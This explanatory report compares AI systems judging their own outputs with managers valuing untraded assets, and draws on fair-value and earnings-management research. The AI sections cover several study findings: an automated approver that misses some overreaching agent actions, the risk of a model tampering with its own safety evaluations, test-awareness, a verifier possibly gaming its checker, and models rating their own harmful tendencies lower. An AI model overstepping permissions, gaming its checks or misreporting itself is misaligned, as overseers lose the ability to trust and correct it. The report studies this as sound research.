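# When AI systems evaluate their own outputs, and what self-valuation in accounting teaches

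## What does it mean for an AI system to evaluate its own work, and why compare it with accounting?

Self-evaluation in artificial intelligence is a model's assessment of an output that it, or a copy of it, produced. The models in this report are mostly large language models, which learn from very large collections of text to write answers, computer code and reports. A model can grade an essay it has just written, but more often the grader is a new run of the same model, with no memory of writing the essay, or a related model from the same developer. Researchers call a language model that grades outputs a judge. A model family is a group of models from one developer that share architecture, training data or ancestry.

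Accountants have had a similar arrangement for decades. Companies own many assets that nobody trades, and the managers who know those assets best estimate their value, even when their own pay or their company's access to capital depends on the estimate. These estimates are often informative, but few investors would take them on trust. Accounting researchers have had a long time to study when to believe an interested party's estimate, while the evidence on AI judges is much more recent.

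### Four uses of self-evaluation

The practice developed between 2022 and 2024. In Constitutional AI, a method the AI company Anthropic published in December 2022, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers using a written list of principles. Its comparisons between answers then replaced some of the human ratings in training. Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues published in 2023, had one model write a draft, then comment on it and revise it several times, with no further training.

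The simplest use is scoring answers. Zheng and colleagues, who popularised the phrase "LLM-as-a-judge" in 2023, had OpenAI's GPT-4 mark several chatbots' answers to 80 two-part questions, including its own. Its verdicts matched human preferences more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. But the researchers already suspected that AI judges favour their own answers.

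Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, traced how far such scoring has spread. Among 3,334 papers on text generation from four research conferences, fewer than 1 percent used a language model as judge before 2023. In 2025 the figure was 46 percent, ahead of human evaluation at 43 percent. Only 16 percent of the 2025 papers checked the judge against people, which is roughly a third of those that used one. The count takes in every kind of LLM judging, so the share in which a model marks its own output is presumably smaller. (Yang and colleagues used language models to read the papers, but they did check. On whether a paper used an LLM judge, the machine reading agreed with human readers for 95 percent of a 110-paper sample.)

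A grade can also serve as the reward in training, the number that training pushes a model to raise. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues at Meta demonstrated a simple version called self-rewarding language models. The model writes several answers to a prompt and grades each out of five. Training then makes the highest-graded answer more likely and the lowest-graded answer less likely, and the updated model writes and grades the next round of answers. Later that year, Meta built the Self-Taught Evaluator, a judge trained on AI-generated examples. In *Who watches the AI watchers?*, Brodsky reports that Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, worries that this kind of loop amplifies any error, like a microphone close to a speaker. The analogy doesn't show how fast the errors grow, or whether they always do.

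Approving actions matters most for agents, which are models that run commands and change files on someone's behalf. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its user before doing anything risky. Since August 2026, an automated check has made that decision by default on most individual and team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Another Claude model does the check. At the time of Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, so an agent running on Sonnet 4.6 had its commands approved by a copy of itself, and an agent running on any other Claude model had them approved by a related model.

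Anthropic's case for the change rests partly on an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one harmless request for permission became a clearly dangerous one. The testers stopped it 13.6 percent of the time, while the automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers set a low bar, though, because they were working in somebody else's test environment, and ordinary users approve 97 percent of such requests anyway. An earlier trial used 52 overreaching actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions, and the check missed 17 percent of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

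Models also help to certify that models are safe. Developers publish their test results for a new model in a system card. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledged that a model with bad aims could tamper with the tools used to measure it. It judged the risk insignificant in this case, partly because it had found no sign of dangerous aims in Opus 4.6. That reasoning is somewhat circular, since the model may have helped to run the tests that looked for those aims.

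Six months later the practice had become more formal. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the reviewer was an instance of the company's Mythos 5 model, which took 24 minutes and began by stating its own conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models". Judges also supply some of the underlying figures. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a safety audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 in which a judge scored 43 percent of transcripts at six or more out of ten for signs that the model had recognised a test and acted on it.

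### Fair value and marking to model

The accounting counterpart starts from fair value, the price an asset would fetch in an orderly sale on the reporting date. Shares in a large listed company have a publicly quoted price, but someone has to estimate the price of a private business or an apartment building. International and American rules sort the inputs to fair value into three levels. Level 1 is a quoted price for the identical asset in an active market. Level 2 covers other observable inputs, such as the price of a similar asset. Level 3 covers inputs that cannot be observed in a market, usually the company's own estimates. Companies must use observable inputs as far as they can.

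Even Level 2 leaves room for judgment. *Trade-offs in the Design of Fair Value Standards* (Kronenberger, Kronenberger and Waldner, 2022) gives the example of a building that a manager can value in two ways. The manager can take the recent sale price of a similar building and adjust it for location and condition, or use average neighbourhood rents to project the building's future income and convert that income into a present value. Both methods start with public data but require adjustments that depend on the manager's private knowledge of the building.

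Accountants speak of marking to model when the value comes out of a formula fed with the company's own assumptions, and of marking to market when it comes from a market price. Suppose an untraded asset pays its owner 10 million a year for ever. A payment next year is worth less than the same payment today, so the valuer shrinks each one by a discount rate *r* for every year of waiting and adds up the results:

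value = 10/(1 + *r*) + 10/(1 + *r*)² + 10/(1 + *r*)³ + … = 10/*r*

At a discount rate of 8 percent, the asset is worth 125 million. At 7 percent, it is worth about 143 million, or 14 percent more. The rate reflects how risky the payments are, and two honest specialists could easily differ by a percentage point. A manager who wants the higher figure can also reach it at 8 percent by assuming that the payments will grow by 1 percent a year. If the company counts changes in fair value as profit, moving from the lower figure to the higher one adds about 18 million to its earnings, nearly two years' worth of the asset's payments, without bringing in any cash.

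Profit and cash differ in most companies. Accruals are the entries that make up the difference, such as a sale that a company records before the customer pays, or a charge that a bank takes now for loans it expects to go bad. They are useful because a bank that ignored its bad loans until the borrowers defaulted would look healthier than it was, but someone has to estimate them. Discretion is the freedom that accounting rules leave a manager in choosing estimates and methods. Earnings management is the use of that freedom to steer reported results towards a desired figure, often without breaking any rule. If a manager skews an ordinary accrual, the error tends to show up in later earnings, for example when borrowers repay or default, but an asset that pays forever has no date by which this must happen.

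In April 2009, under pressure from Congress, the US accounting standard-setter gave bank managers more discretion to decide that a market was inactive and to use internal models even where a market price existed. *Changes in the Measurement of Fair Value* compares banks before and after the change. It treats exactly meeting analysts' quarterly forecasts, or beating them by no more than a cent a share, as a sign of earnings management, because a suspiciously large number of companies report earnings in that range. After the rules loosened, banks whose Level 2 and Level 3 assets had grown were more likely to report such earnings, and investors tended to respond less to those banks' earnings. These are associations, and Level 2 and Level 3 securities differ in kind from Level 1 securities, so the extra discretion may not explain all of the pattern.

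The notorious case is Enron, a Texas energy trader that went bankrupt in December 2001. When it signed a contract, it booked years of expected profit, often based on its own price forecasts. The accounting scholars Gwilliam and Jackson argued in 2008 that Enron's valuations were unreliable because its managers wanted to manipulate earnings.

Companies therefore have an outside accountant, the auditor, who examines their statements for errors large enough to matter. An auditor can check an estimate by testing how the managers reached it, producing a separate estimate, or looking at later events that bear on it. For hard cases, the auditor may hire a valuation specialist. None of these steps gives the true value of the perpetual asset. An auditor who prefers a discount rate of 7.5 percent gets 133 million, and can hardly call either 125 million or 143 million wrong.

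### Bias and noise in a report

One simple equation covers the manager's valuation and the judge's score alike:

report = true quality + bias + noise

Noise is error that averages out over many assessments, while bias is error in a consistent direction, which averaging doesn't remove. Suppose a judge's scores on a ten-point scale vary randomly by about one point and are also half a point too high on average. Averaging a hundred independent scores reduces the random error to about a tenth of a point but leaves the half-point bias unchanged. Repetition also doesn't fix shared errors, which are mistakes that the producer and checker both tend to make. If a model has learned a wrong date, its copies will probably have learned it too, and they will accept the date every time.

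In accounting theory the bias has a cause. Kronenberger and colleagues, building on a model that Fischer and Verrecchia published in 2000, give the manager a payoff of θ*P* − *c*(*r* − *E*)². This time *r* is the reported value, and *E* is the honest estimate under the rules. *P* is the market price of the firm, θ is how much the manager cares about that price, and *c* is the cost of misreporting, whether from internal oversight or from penalties. If each extra unit in the report lifts the price by ψ, then a small further stretch gains the manager θψ and costs 2*c*(*r* − *E*). The manager stops where gain and cost are equal:

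*r* = *E* + θψ/2*c*

So the bias grows with the manager's stake and with investors' readiness to believe reports, and it shrinks as the manager stands to lose more from misreporting. The report is also noisy because even the honest estimate *E* misses the true value. Investors can subtract the bias they expect on average, but they can't undo it exactly because they don't know any particular manager's θ.

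The model also casts doubt on an assumption behind the three levels, that observable inputs keep managers honest. Kronenberger and colleagues find that when oversight is moderate and the asset's value is uncertain enough, a rule favouring unobservable inputs would make reports both less biased and more informative. Field studies have produced mixed results on whether Level 2 or Level 3 values are more informative to investors.

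### How far the comparison goes

AI outputs can be sorted into something like accounting's levels. A program that passes a thorough test suite has the closest equivalent to a quoted price. A translation can be compared with a reference translation, much as a building can be compared with a similar one that sold last month. A research plan, or the claim that a model is safe to release, usually has no such benchmark, so a judge's score for it resembles a Level 3 value. Private knowledge is also a feature of both settings, at least in principle. A manager knows things about the building that buyers don't, and a model may carry information about how it produced an answer that the finished text doesn't show. The result also affects the party that reports it. A manager's bonus may depend on the value, and when a model's grades serve as reward, they determine which of its habits training will strengthen.

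The comparison with accounting is weakest on the source of the bias. A manager wants things and can lose a job or go to prison, but a model acting as judge has no salary and cannot be fined, so θ and *c* have no obvious counterpart inside it. The model may still err in its own favour, because the gap in knowledge that caused a mistake also keeps it from noticing the mistake, or because it gives familiar phrasing a higher mark. The remedies that follow from the formula, stiffer penalties and smaller stakes, don't reduce that kind of bias. They are relevant to the developer, who picks the judge, writes its instructions and decides which results to publish. Anthropic, for example, had a commercial interest in releasing Opus 4.6, whether or not the model had any interests.

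AI self-evaluation is easier to study in one respect, because researchers can easily have a model evaluate the same work a hundred times with no memory of earlier attempts, or without knowing whose work it is. They can't have a chief executive value a building under those conditions. When Anthropic designed the approver for Claude Code, it tried letting the approver read the agent's own commentary and the output of its tools. The approver did worse at catching overreaching actions, so the company now shows it only the user's messages and the agent's commands.

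## What can the producer know that an outside checker cannot?

Hiding the agent's commentary helped Anthropic's approver, but what a producer says about its own work can also contain information that no outsider has. Mortgage servicing rights are an example from accounting. A bank that sells a mortgage often keeps collecting the borrower's payments for a yearly fee, typically 0.25 percent of the outstanding balance, or about $375 in the first year on a $150,000 loan. The right to those fees is an asset, and its value depends mostly on how long the fees last. When interest rates fall, many borrowers refinance and the fees stop. The Federal Reserve considers it best to value these rights loan by loan, so that the total reflects each loan's risks, and usually only the bank has the loan records.

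### Managers' private knowledge

Accounting researchers used these rights to compare managers' inputs with market inputs at 82 banks, which held more than 85 percent of the American market. Some banks reported Level 2 values, based on market inputs, and others Level 3 values, based on their own. The researchers expressed each value as a multiple of the yearly fee, so a right worth 1 percent of the loan balance, with a fee of 0.25 percent, has a multiple of four. Banks whose fees last longer should have higher multiples, and this relationship was stronger for Level 3 values than for Level 2 values. Only the Level 3 multiples were lower where measures of risk were higher.

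The likely explanation is that managers knew their own loans, while market inputs reflected a more typical loan, especially when few servicing rights were being traded. But the sample was small and the banks were not assigned to a level at random, so those that used Level 3 may have been better at valuation. The result also doesn't show that the values were unbiased. If every Level 3 bank had overstated its rights by 10 percent, higher values would still have correlated with longer-lasting fees.

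The same question arises for a company's profits as a whole. Researchers can't observe managers' discretion, so they predict each company's accruals from figures such as its sales growth and equipment, and call the remainder discretionary. In *The pricing of discretionary accruals*, Subramanyam (1996) found that investors value this remainder. This could mean either that managers were using their discretion to convey something real or that they were fooling investors. Subramanyam favoured the first explanation, because discretionary accruals also predicted later profits and changes in dividends.

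Both may be partly true. In *The Mispricing of Abnormal Accruals*, Xie (2001) studied about 7,500 companies from 1971 to 1992. An extra dollar of discretionary accruals was associated with 57 cents of extra earnings the following year, compared with 73 cents for an extra dollar of cash flow. Investors priced the accruals as if the figure were 69 cents. So discretionary accruals helped predict earnings, but investors overvalued them.

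A manager needs some idea of next year's profits to do income smoothing well, that is, to use accruals to even out profits from year to year, even though the practice sounds like concealment. A manager who expects a good year can safely bring some of its profit forward, but doing so before a bad year would make that year worse. Tucker and Zarowin (2005), in *Does Income Smoothing Improve Earnings Informativeness?*, measured smoothing by how strongly a company's discretionary accruals moved against its underlying profit over five years. They then looked at whether a year's share return reflected the company's earnings over the next three years.

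Across 17,019 company-years, share returns were more strongly linked to future earnings at companies that smoothed their earnings more. Moving from the bottom to the top of an industry's smoothing ranking raised the coefficient linking returns to future earnings by about 0.31. With controls for company size, growth, earnings volatility, analyst coverage and institutional ownership, the increase shrank to about 0.13. Interpreting these figures also requires assuming that share prices are roughly right, which Xie's results give some reason to doubt.

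By contrast, *Changes in the Measurement of Fair Value* linked the looser rules of 2009 to more earnings management and a weaker response from investors. About 10 percent of its 3,431 bank-quarters just met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts. After the rules changed, growth in a bank's Level 2 and Level 3 assets was associated with an increase of roughly 3.5 percentage points in the probability of such a result. Before the change, there was no significant link. The finding is somewhat fragile, because it mostly disappeared when the researchers replaced a yes-or-no measure of growth with the actual amount.

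The two bank studies conflict less than they seem to. The servicing rights study compared values with how the fees behaved. The study of the 2009 change looked at forecasts and share prices, and did not check the values against later cash flows. Investors who distrust a number will respond less to it even if it is accurate. The circumstances also differed, because banks had lobbied for the 2009 change to avoid reporting large losses and may well have used the new freedom to do so.

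### How well models predict their own success

A model has no loan files, but something in its computation might still indicate whether its answer is right. Researchers usually test this by asking the model for its probability of success and comparing that with the results. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition of calibration, which is that a confidence of 90 percent should correspond to a 90 percent chance of being correct.

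Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks. It assigns 60 of them a 90 percent chance of success and the other 40 a 30 percent chance. If 54 tasks in the first group and 12 in the second succeed, the model is perfectly calibrated, and its user knows which group to check. A second model with the same 66 successes could assign every task a 66 percent chance. It would be just as well calibrated, but its estimates wouldn't help the user decide which tasks to check. A third model could assign 95 percent to the first group and 70 percent to the second. It would predict 85 successes instead of 66, but its estimates would sort the tasks as well as the first model's did.

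The usual measure of sorting is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher number than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The first and third models both score 0.82, while the second scores 0.5, the same as guessing. A user with a record of past results can correct for the third model's overconfidence by reading 95 as 90 and 70 as 30, but no such adjustment would help with the second model.

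Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were well calibrated when they evaluated their own answers, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). Predicting success at practical tasks has proved harder. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chances on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve.

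In the second experiment, a model could accept or decline nine contracts in turn, earning a dollar for each success and losing a dollar for each failure. The researchers chose tasks that the model had a 50 percent chance of being able to do. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 began to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious, but no better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even.

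*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models of late 2025 on 100 difficult software tasks. For each task, a new instance of the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after reading the finished code.

| Model | Success predicted after the work | Actual success | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
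|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The instances that read the finished code had more information, yet sorted successes from failures slightly worse. With only 100 tasks, the difference could be chance, but one case suggests a possible cause. Before the work on a web browser's dark mode, one instance estimated a 45 percent chance of success because the code would need the exact name of a setting that was hard to look up. After the work, another instance found the logic sound and estimated 82 percent, but the code failed.

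Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell by about the same amount for good and bad code. The other two models' confidence fell more for code that failed, which would make it better at separating good code from bad, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Overconfidence has persisted in newer models. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of success on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41. Poorly calibrated estimates can still be useful. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that on many tasks models were more accurate when they gave more extreme probabilities, so a user could rely on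 only those predictions.

Training can also help. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes an agent, a fairly small model in text-based games, that earned a reward when its stated confidence matched the outcome. It learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, but there was much less evidence that it could tell which of several attempts at the same task would fail. That is a significant limit, because an outsider with the agent's record could also learn which tasks it tends to fail. Private knowledge should be more visible in the agent's predictions about individual attempts.

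### When checking is easier than producing

A model may benefit from rechecking its own work even without private knowledge, because checking is often easier than producing. Solving a sudoku can take a long search, but anyone can check a completed grid in a minute. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) notes that any checker can serve as a producer by proposing candidates and testing each one. Producing differs from checking in the amount of search it requires.

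The generation-verification gap measures this advantage. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines it by comparing how often a single answer from the model is right with how often the chosen answer is right when the model writes several and a checker picks one. The gap is positive if picking does better. Suppose a model is right 40 percent of the time and writes five independent answers. The chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 percent. A perfect checker would raise accuracy to 92 percent, while one that picked at random would leave it at 40. A model checking its own answers usually falls in between, but it could do worse than 40 percent if it tended to rate its typical mistakes above correct answers.

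*Mind the Gap* (2024) treats a positive gap as a sign that a model has something to learn from its own verdicts. But the gap depends on the task. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that earlier researchers found no gap on a set of factual questions. Its own experiments with invented facts found one, but only within a certain range of exposure to the facts in training. When the checker can only judge quality approximately, as with an essay, picking the best of several answers raises the average quality but doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is good.

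In 2025, AI models often declared flawed mathematical proofs valid, even though proofs might seem ideal for self-checking. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a better checker. They collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians marked a sample of the proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers then trained a verifier to write a report on each proof and mark it, rewarding it more the closer its mark came to the mathematicians'.

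This left a loophole, since a verifier could give a bad proof the right mark and invent the errors that justified it. The researchers therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the errors in a report were real and supported the mark. Mathematicians supplied the training examples, as they had for the verifier. When the verifier's reward also depended on the meta-verifier's assessment, the average quality of its reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its marks remained as accurate as before. But the quality scores came from the meta-verifier, so some of the improvement may reflect the verifier learning to satisfy it.

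The model that wrote the proofs was too lenient with itself. Asked to write a proof and grade it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The researchers changed its reward to:

reward = 0.76 × mark for the proof + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-grade × quality of the self-analysis

The model earns 0.24 for a worthless proof if it grades the proof at zero and correctly explains why, but nothing if it calls the proof perfect. It earns 1 for a perfect proof with an accurate grade and a good analysis. The model does best by finding and fixing its errors before it submits the proof.

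After this training, the model's self-grades were informative. On problems from the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the proofs it rated best out of 32 attempts scored well above its average proof. DeepSeek's own verifier assigned those scores, so human marks are better evidence. With a great deal of computing power, a single model wrote, checked and revised its proofs and solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, when the best human score was 90. Mathematicians assessed those proofs. When the model did not fully solve a problem, it typically identified the real faults in its own work.

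In the last two rounds of training, an automated process replaced human marking entirely. It produced many reports on each proof and used repeated meta-verification to decide which alleged errors were real. But the original verifier and meta-verifier had been trained on mathematicians' marks, so the model's skill at judging itself came partly from outside.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve their reasoning when asked to correct it without outside feedback. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) explains that the source of the feedback matters. If a model repairs a program after a test reveals an error, the repair doesn't show that the model could have found the error alone.

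By mid-2025, *Reinforce LLM Reasoning through Multi-Agent Reflection* (2025) described the evidence on unaided self-correction as mixed. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) showed that models could recover from errors researchers had inserted into their reasoning. An inserted error is probably easier to notice than one that comes from the model's own misunderstanding. Later that year, *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found significant gains with and without outside help, although the gains were steadier with help. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reported that some leading models still struggled to correct themselves unaided. The 2023 finding is best read as describing models with little training in judging their own work.

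### Does the self-assessment add anything?

A self-assessment can be accurate and still be redundant. If a model predicts that it will fail at a task that anyone can see is hard, its prediction adds nothing. To test for private knowledge, researchers can ask whether the self-assessment still predicts the outcome for someone who already has an outsider's assessment. As a regression, this is:

outcome = *a* + *b* × outsider's assessment + *c* × self-assessment + error

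If *c* is above zero, the producer has added information. The research on servicing rights wasn't quite this test, because each bank reported its rights at either Level 2 or Level 3, leaving no second value to compare. Xie's work comes closer, because its 57-cent figure comes from an equation that also includes cash flow and the accruals one would expect from the company's sales and equipment. Discretionary accruals therefore added information beyond what an outsider could work out, although some of them may reflect unusual events rather than managers' judgment.

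Language models have done rather badly on similar tests. Xiao and colleagues trained models to predict whether Llama3-70B, a model from Meta, would answer exam questions correctly. Llama3-70B predicted its own results with 77.6 percent accuracy, while Qwen2.5-72B, from a different developer, reached 78.2 percent. A track record was more useful than self-prediction, since a much smaller model trained on the past results of eight models was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than Llama3-70B's own confidence.

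*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's internal activity contains information about its own correctness that another model's activity lacks. The researchers recorded a model's activity as it read a question, then trained a simple classifier to predict from this whether its answer would be right. Classifiers that used another model's activity generally did about as well, but the models were right and wrong on mostly the same questions, which could have hidden a difference. When only one of the two models was right, a model's own activity predicted its success about 5 percent better than the other model's activity on factual questions, but no better in mathematics.

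This makes sense if a model's private knowledge is mainly about what it remembers. Whether a model has learned an obscure date depends on its training, while another capable model can often recognize that an equation is hard. The classifiers read the model's internal activity directly, so the result doesn't show that the model would report this knowledge if asked.

Models seem to know even less about their general tendencies. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure, then compared the estimates with measured behaviour. After accounting for how other models behaved, they found a correlation of only 0.04 between a model's description of itself and its behaviour, where 1 is perfect. This was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The correlation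 was 0.12 when the models saw the exact test questions.

Asking a model about "capable AI agents in general" predicted its behaviour about as well as asking it about itself. The general question also avoided a bias in the model's own favour. Models gave rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanation of its answer was more useful for predicting its behaviour than an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. The conflicting results may be compatible, because explaining one answer is different from estimating a general tendency. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that information about a response to a single prompt can be present in the computation that produces it, whereas no single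 computation contains the rate at which a model gives in across hundreds of conversations. Similarly, a bank manager may know a particular loan well but have little idea how often past valuations proved too high, which an outsider could find out from the records.

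## How do managers use discretion when money depends on the value, and how is it detected?

Even with the records, researchers can't measure a manager's bias directly, because nobody knows what an untraded asset was really worth. They have used four substitutes for the true value: a forecast of what the company would normally have reported, the pattern of results around a target, other owners' values for the same asset, and what happened later. All four can make an honest manager look dishonest. The evidence is more convincing when the suspicious part of a value is larger for managers who have more to gain from it.

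### Forecasting the normal level

In 1991, the accounting researcher Jennifer Jones studied 23 American companies whose industries had asked the government for protection from imports. Officials considered an industry's profits when they decided whether imports were harming it, so the managers had a reason to report low ones. Jones predicted each company's accruals with a regression:

accruals/*A* = *a* × (1/*A*) + *b* × (change in sales/*A*) + *c* × (property and equipment/*A*) + error

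*A* is the company's total assets at the start of the year, and dividing by it puts large and small companies on the same scale. The coefficient *b* is normally positive, because a company that sells more is usually owed more by its customers and keeps more stock. The coefficient *c* is normally negative, because the yearly charge for wear on machines lowers profit without using any cash.

Jones estimated the coefficients from each company's earlier years and used them to predict its accruals during the import investigation. Actual accruals were significantly lower than predicted, which suggests that managers had lowered reported profits. The discretionary accruals that Subramanyam and Xie studied came from regressions of this kind.

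Take a company that starts the year with assets of 200 million, including 80 million of property and equipment, and increases its sales by 60 million. If *b* is 0.2, *c* is −0.05 and *a* is small enough to ignore, then:

expected accruals/*A* = 0.2 × 60/200 − 0.05 × 80/200 = 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04

The regression predicts accruals of 4 percent of assets, or 8 million. If the company reports 7 percent, or 14 million, a researcher would record the unexplained 3 percent, or 6 million, as discretionary accruals.

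But perhaps the company opened ten shops in December and spent 6 million on stock for them. It has paid the cash, but it won't record the expense until it sells the goods, so its accruals are 6 million higher. The extra sales will come next year, and the regression includes only this year's. Fast-growing companies routinely buy stock ahead of sales, so they can appear to be manipulating their profits when they are only preparing to grow. Collins, Pungaliya and Vijh showed in 2017 that the usual models flag growing companies far too often in quarterly data. This is a problem because companies often have the most to gain from high profits when they are growing, for example when they are about to sell new shares.

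A popular modification makes the growth problem worse. If a manager invents sales to customers who supposedly haven't paid yet, the higher sales raise the accruals that the regression predicts, which hides part of the fraud. In 1995, Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney therefore subtracted the increase in unpaid customer bills from the increase in sales. This exposes invented sales, but it makes every genuine credit sale look suspicious too. They also found that none of the common models was good at detecting manipulation of 1 to 5 percent of assets, which includes the 3 percent in the example.

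The same approach works for fair values, with the same difficulty. In *Big Bath Accounting using Fair Value Measurement Discretion during the Financial Crisis*, Fiechter and Meyer collected the Level 3 gains and losses that 552 listed American banks reported from January 2008 to March 2009. Most were changes in the value of assets the banks still owned. They predicted these figures from each bank's Level 3 holdings, size, debt, share price and other results, and treated the part they could not predict as discretion.

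Banks that were already doing very badly had significantly larger unexplained losses. This is consistent with a "big bath", in which a company that can't avoid a terrible quarter writes its assets down further than necessary. Investors already expect bad news, and the company can later raise the values and report the increase as profit.

The regression explained a respectable 45 percent of the variation in Level 3 gains and losses. The remaining 55 percent includes the effects of everything it left out, such as the quality of each bank's assets. A bank with worse mortgage securities than its rivals could have had a terrible quarter and large unexplained losses without any manipulation.

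Fiechter and Meyer also found that the worst performers were more likely to use their earlier write-downs to turn a loss into a profit in the next quarter. This finding is weaker because it assumes that each bank reversed its whole unexplained loss within three months. A bank with an unexplained loss of 10 million and a profit of 4 million in the next quarter would count as having turned a loss of 6 million into a profit, even if it hadn't raised the value of anything.

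### Bunching around a target

Bonus plans can give managers a reason to take a "big bath", which means recording extra losses in a year that is already bad. Suppose a plan pays the managers 5 percent of any profit between 20 million and 50 million, so each extra million in that range is worth 50,000 to them. If profit is heading for 12 million, they will get no bonus, so an extra write-down costs them nothing and makes next year's target easier to reach. If profit is heading for 60 million, the last 10 million earns them nothing, so they would rather save it for next year.

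In 1985, Paul Healy looked for this pattern at 94 large American companies. Under bonus plans with both a floor and a cap, accruals reduced profit in about 90 percent of the years when results fell outside that range, and in just over half of the years when results fell inside it.

Part of this pattern is arithmetic, though. Profit is cash flow plus accruals, so a group of years with very low profits will include many in which accruals happened to be low. To deal with this, Gaver, Gaver and Austin (1995) sorted years by profit before discretionary accruals. They found that managers tended to raise profit when it was heading below the floor, the opposite of a big bath. Holthausen, Larcker and Sloan (1995) used confidential data on managers' actual bonuses and confirmed that managers held profit back once they had reached the cap, but found no sign that they deepened losses below the floor.

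Even without a bonus plan, managers would rather report a small profit than a small loss. In 1997, Burgstahler and Dichev divided American companies' annual profits by their market values and counted the companies in each narrow band. If managers had no influence over the result, neighbouring bands should contain similar numbers of companies. Burgstahler and Dichev found far fewer companies than expected just below zero, and far more just above it. They estimated that 30 to 44 percent of companies heading for a small loss had managed their earnings to report a profit.

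This method has the great advantage of not requiring a model of normal accruals, but it can't show which companies cheated or how. A manager can turn a small loss into a small profit by assuming that more customers will pay their bills, or by cancelling an advertising campaign, which doesn't involve valuation.

Some researchers doubted that managers had much to do with the missing losses. Durtschi and Easton argued in 2005 that dividing earnings by market value helped to create the gap. Suppose one company earns one cent per share and trades at $5, while another loses one cent per share and trades at $1. Both are one cent from zero, but as a share of market value the first has a profit of 0.2 percent and the second a loss of 1 percent. Investors tend to put a lower price on companies that lose money, so the division pushes small losses away from zero and leaves small profits close to it.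 In 2007, Beaver, McNichols and Nelson added that taxes pull profitable companies' earnings towards zero, while large one-off charges push loss-making companies further below it.

Two studies offer good replies to this. Jacob and Jorgensen (2007) added up profits over four quarters that did not match the company's financial year. Taxes and share prices should affect these totals much as they affect financial-year profits, but the gap below zero was much smaller. Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson (2015) reported that the gap had disappeared after 2002, when Congress introduced tougher penalties for false accounts, even though dividing by market value worked the same way as before. Managers' choices probably did account for many of the missing losses, but the size of the gap is a poor guide to how many managers made such choices. The research on the 2009 fair value rules calls for the same caution,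 because it treated narrowly beating a forecast as a sign of earnings management.

### Comparing owners of the same security

Two insurers that own the same bond are entitled to the same payments on the same dates. If most owners value it at 100 and one values it at 104, the difference can't be due to the borrower. American insurers have to give regulators a value for each security they hold, so researchers can make this comparison on a large scale.

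Hanley, Jagolinzer and Nikolova (2018), in *Strategic estimation of asset fair values*, measured how far each insurer's value for a security exceeded the consensus among all the insurers that held it. Values were higher when insurers made their own estimates, whichever level of the fair value hierarchy they reported. Insurers with stronger incentives to appear financially healthy were more likely to make their own estimates, and their portfolios were more inflated as a result. Some listed insurers inflated values in this way but reported using Level 2 inputs, which may have made the inflation harder to notice.

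The consensus is the most common value among the holders. In *Fair Value Opinion Shopping or Unbiased Reporting?*, Hanley and colleagues compared it with the prices of large year-end sales, for corporate bonds that had them, and found no significant difference. This check matters because all the holders could be wrong together. It is less reassuring for bonds that nobody trades, whose values are most likely to be wrong. Insurers took about 94 percent of their values from outside sources, so the consensus was largely the opinion of those sources.

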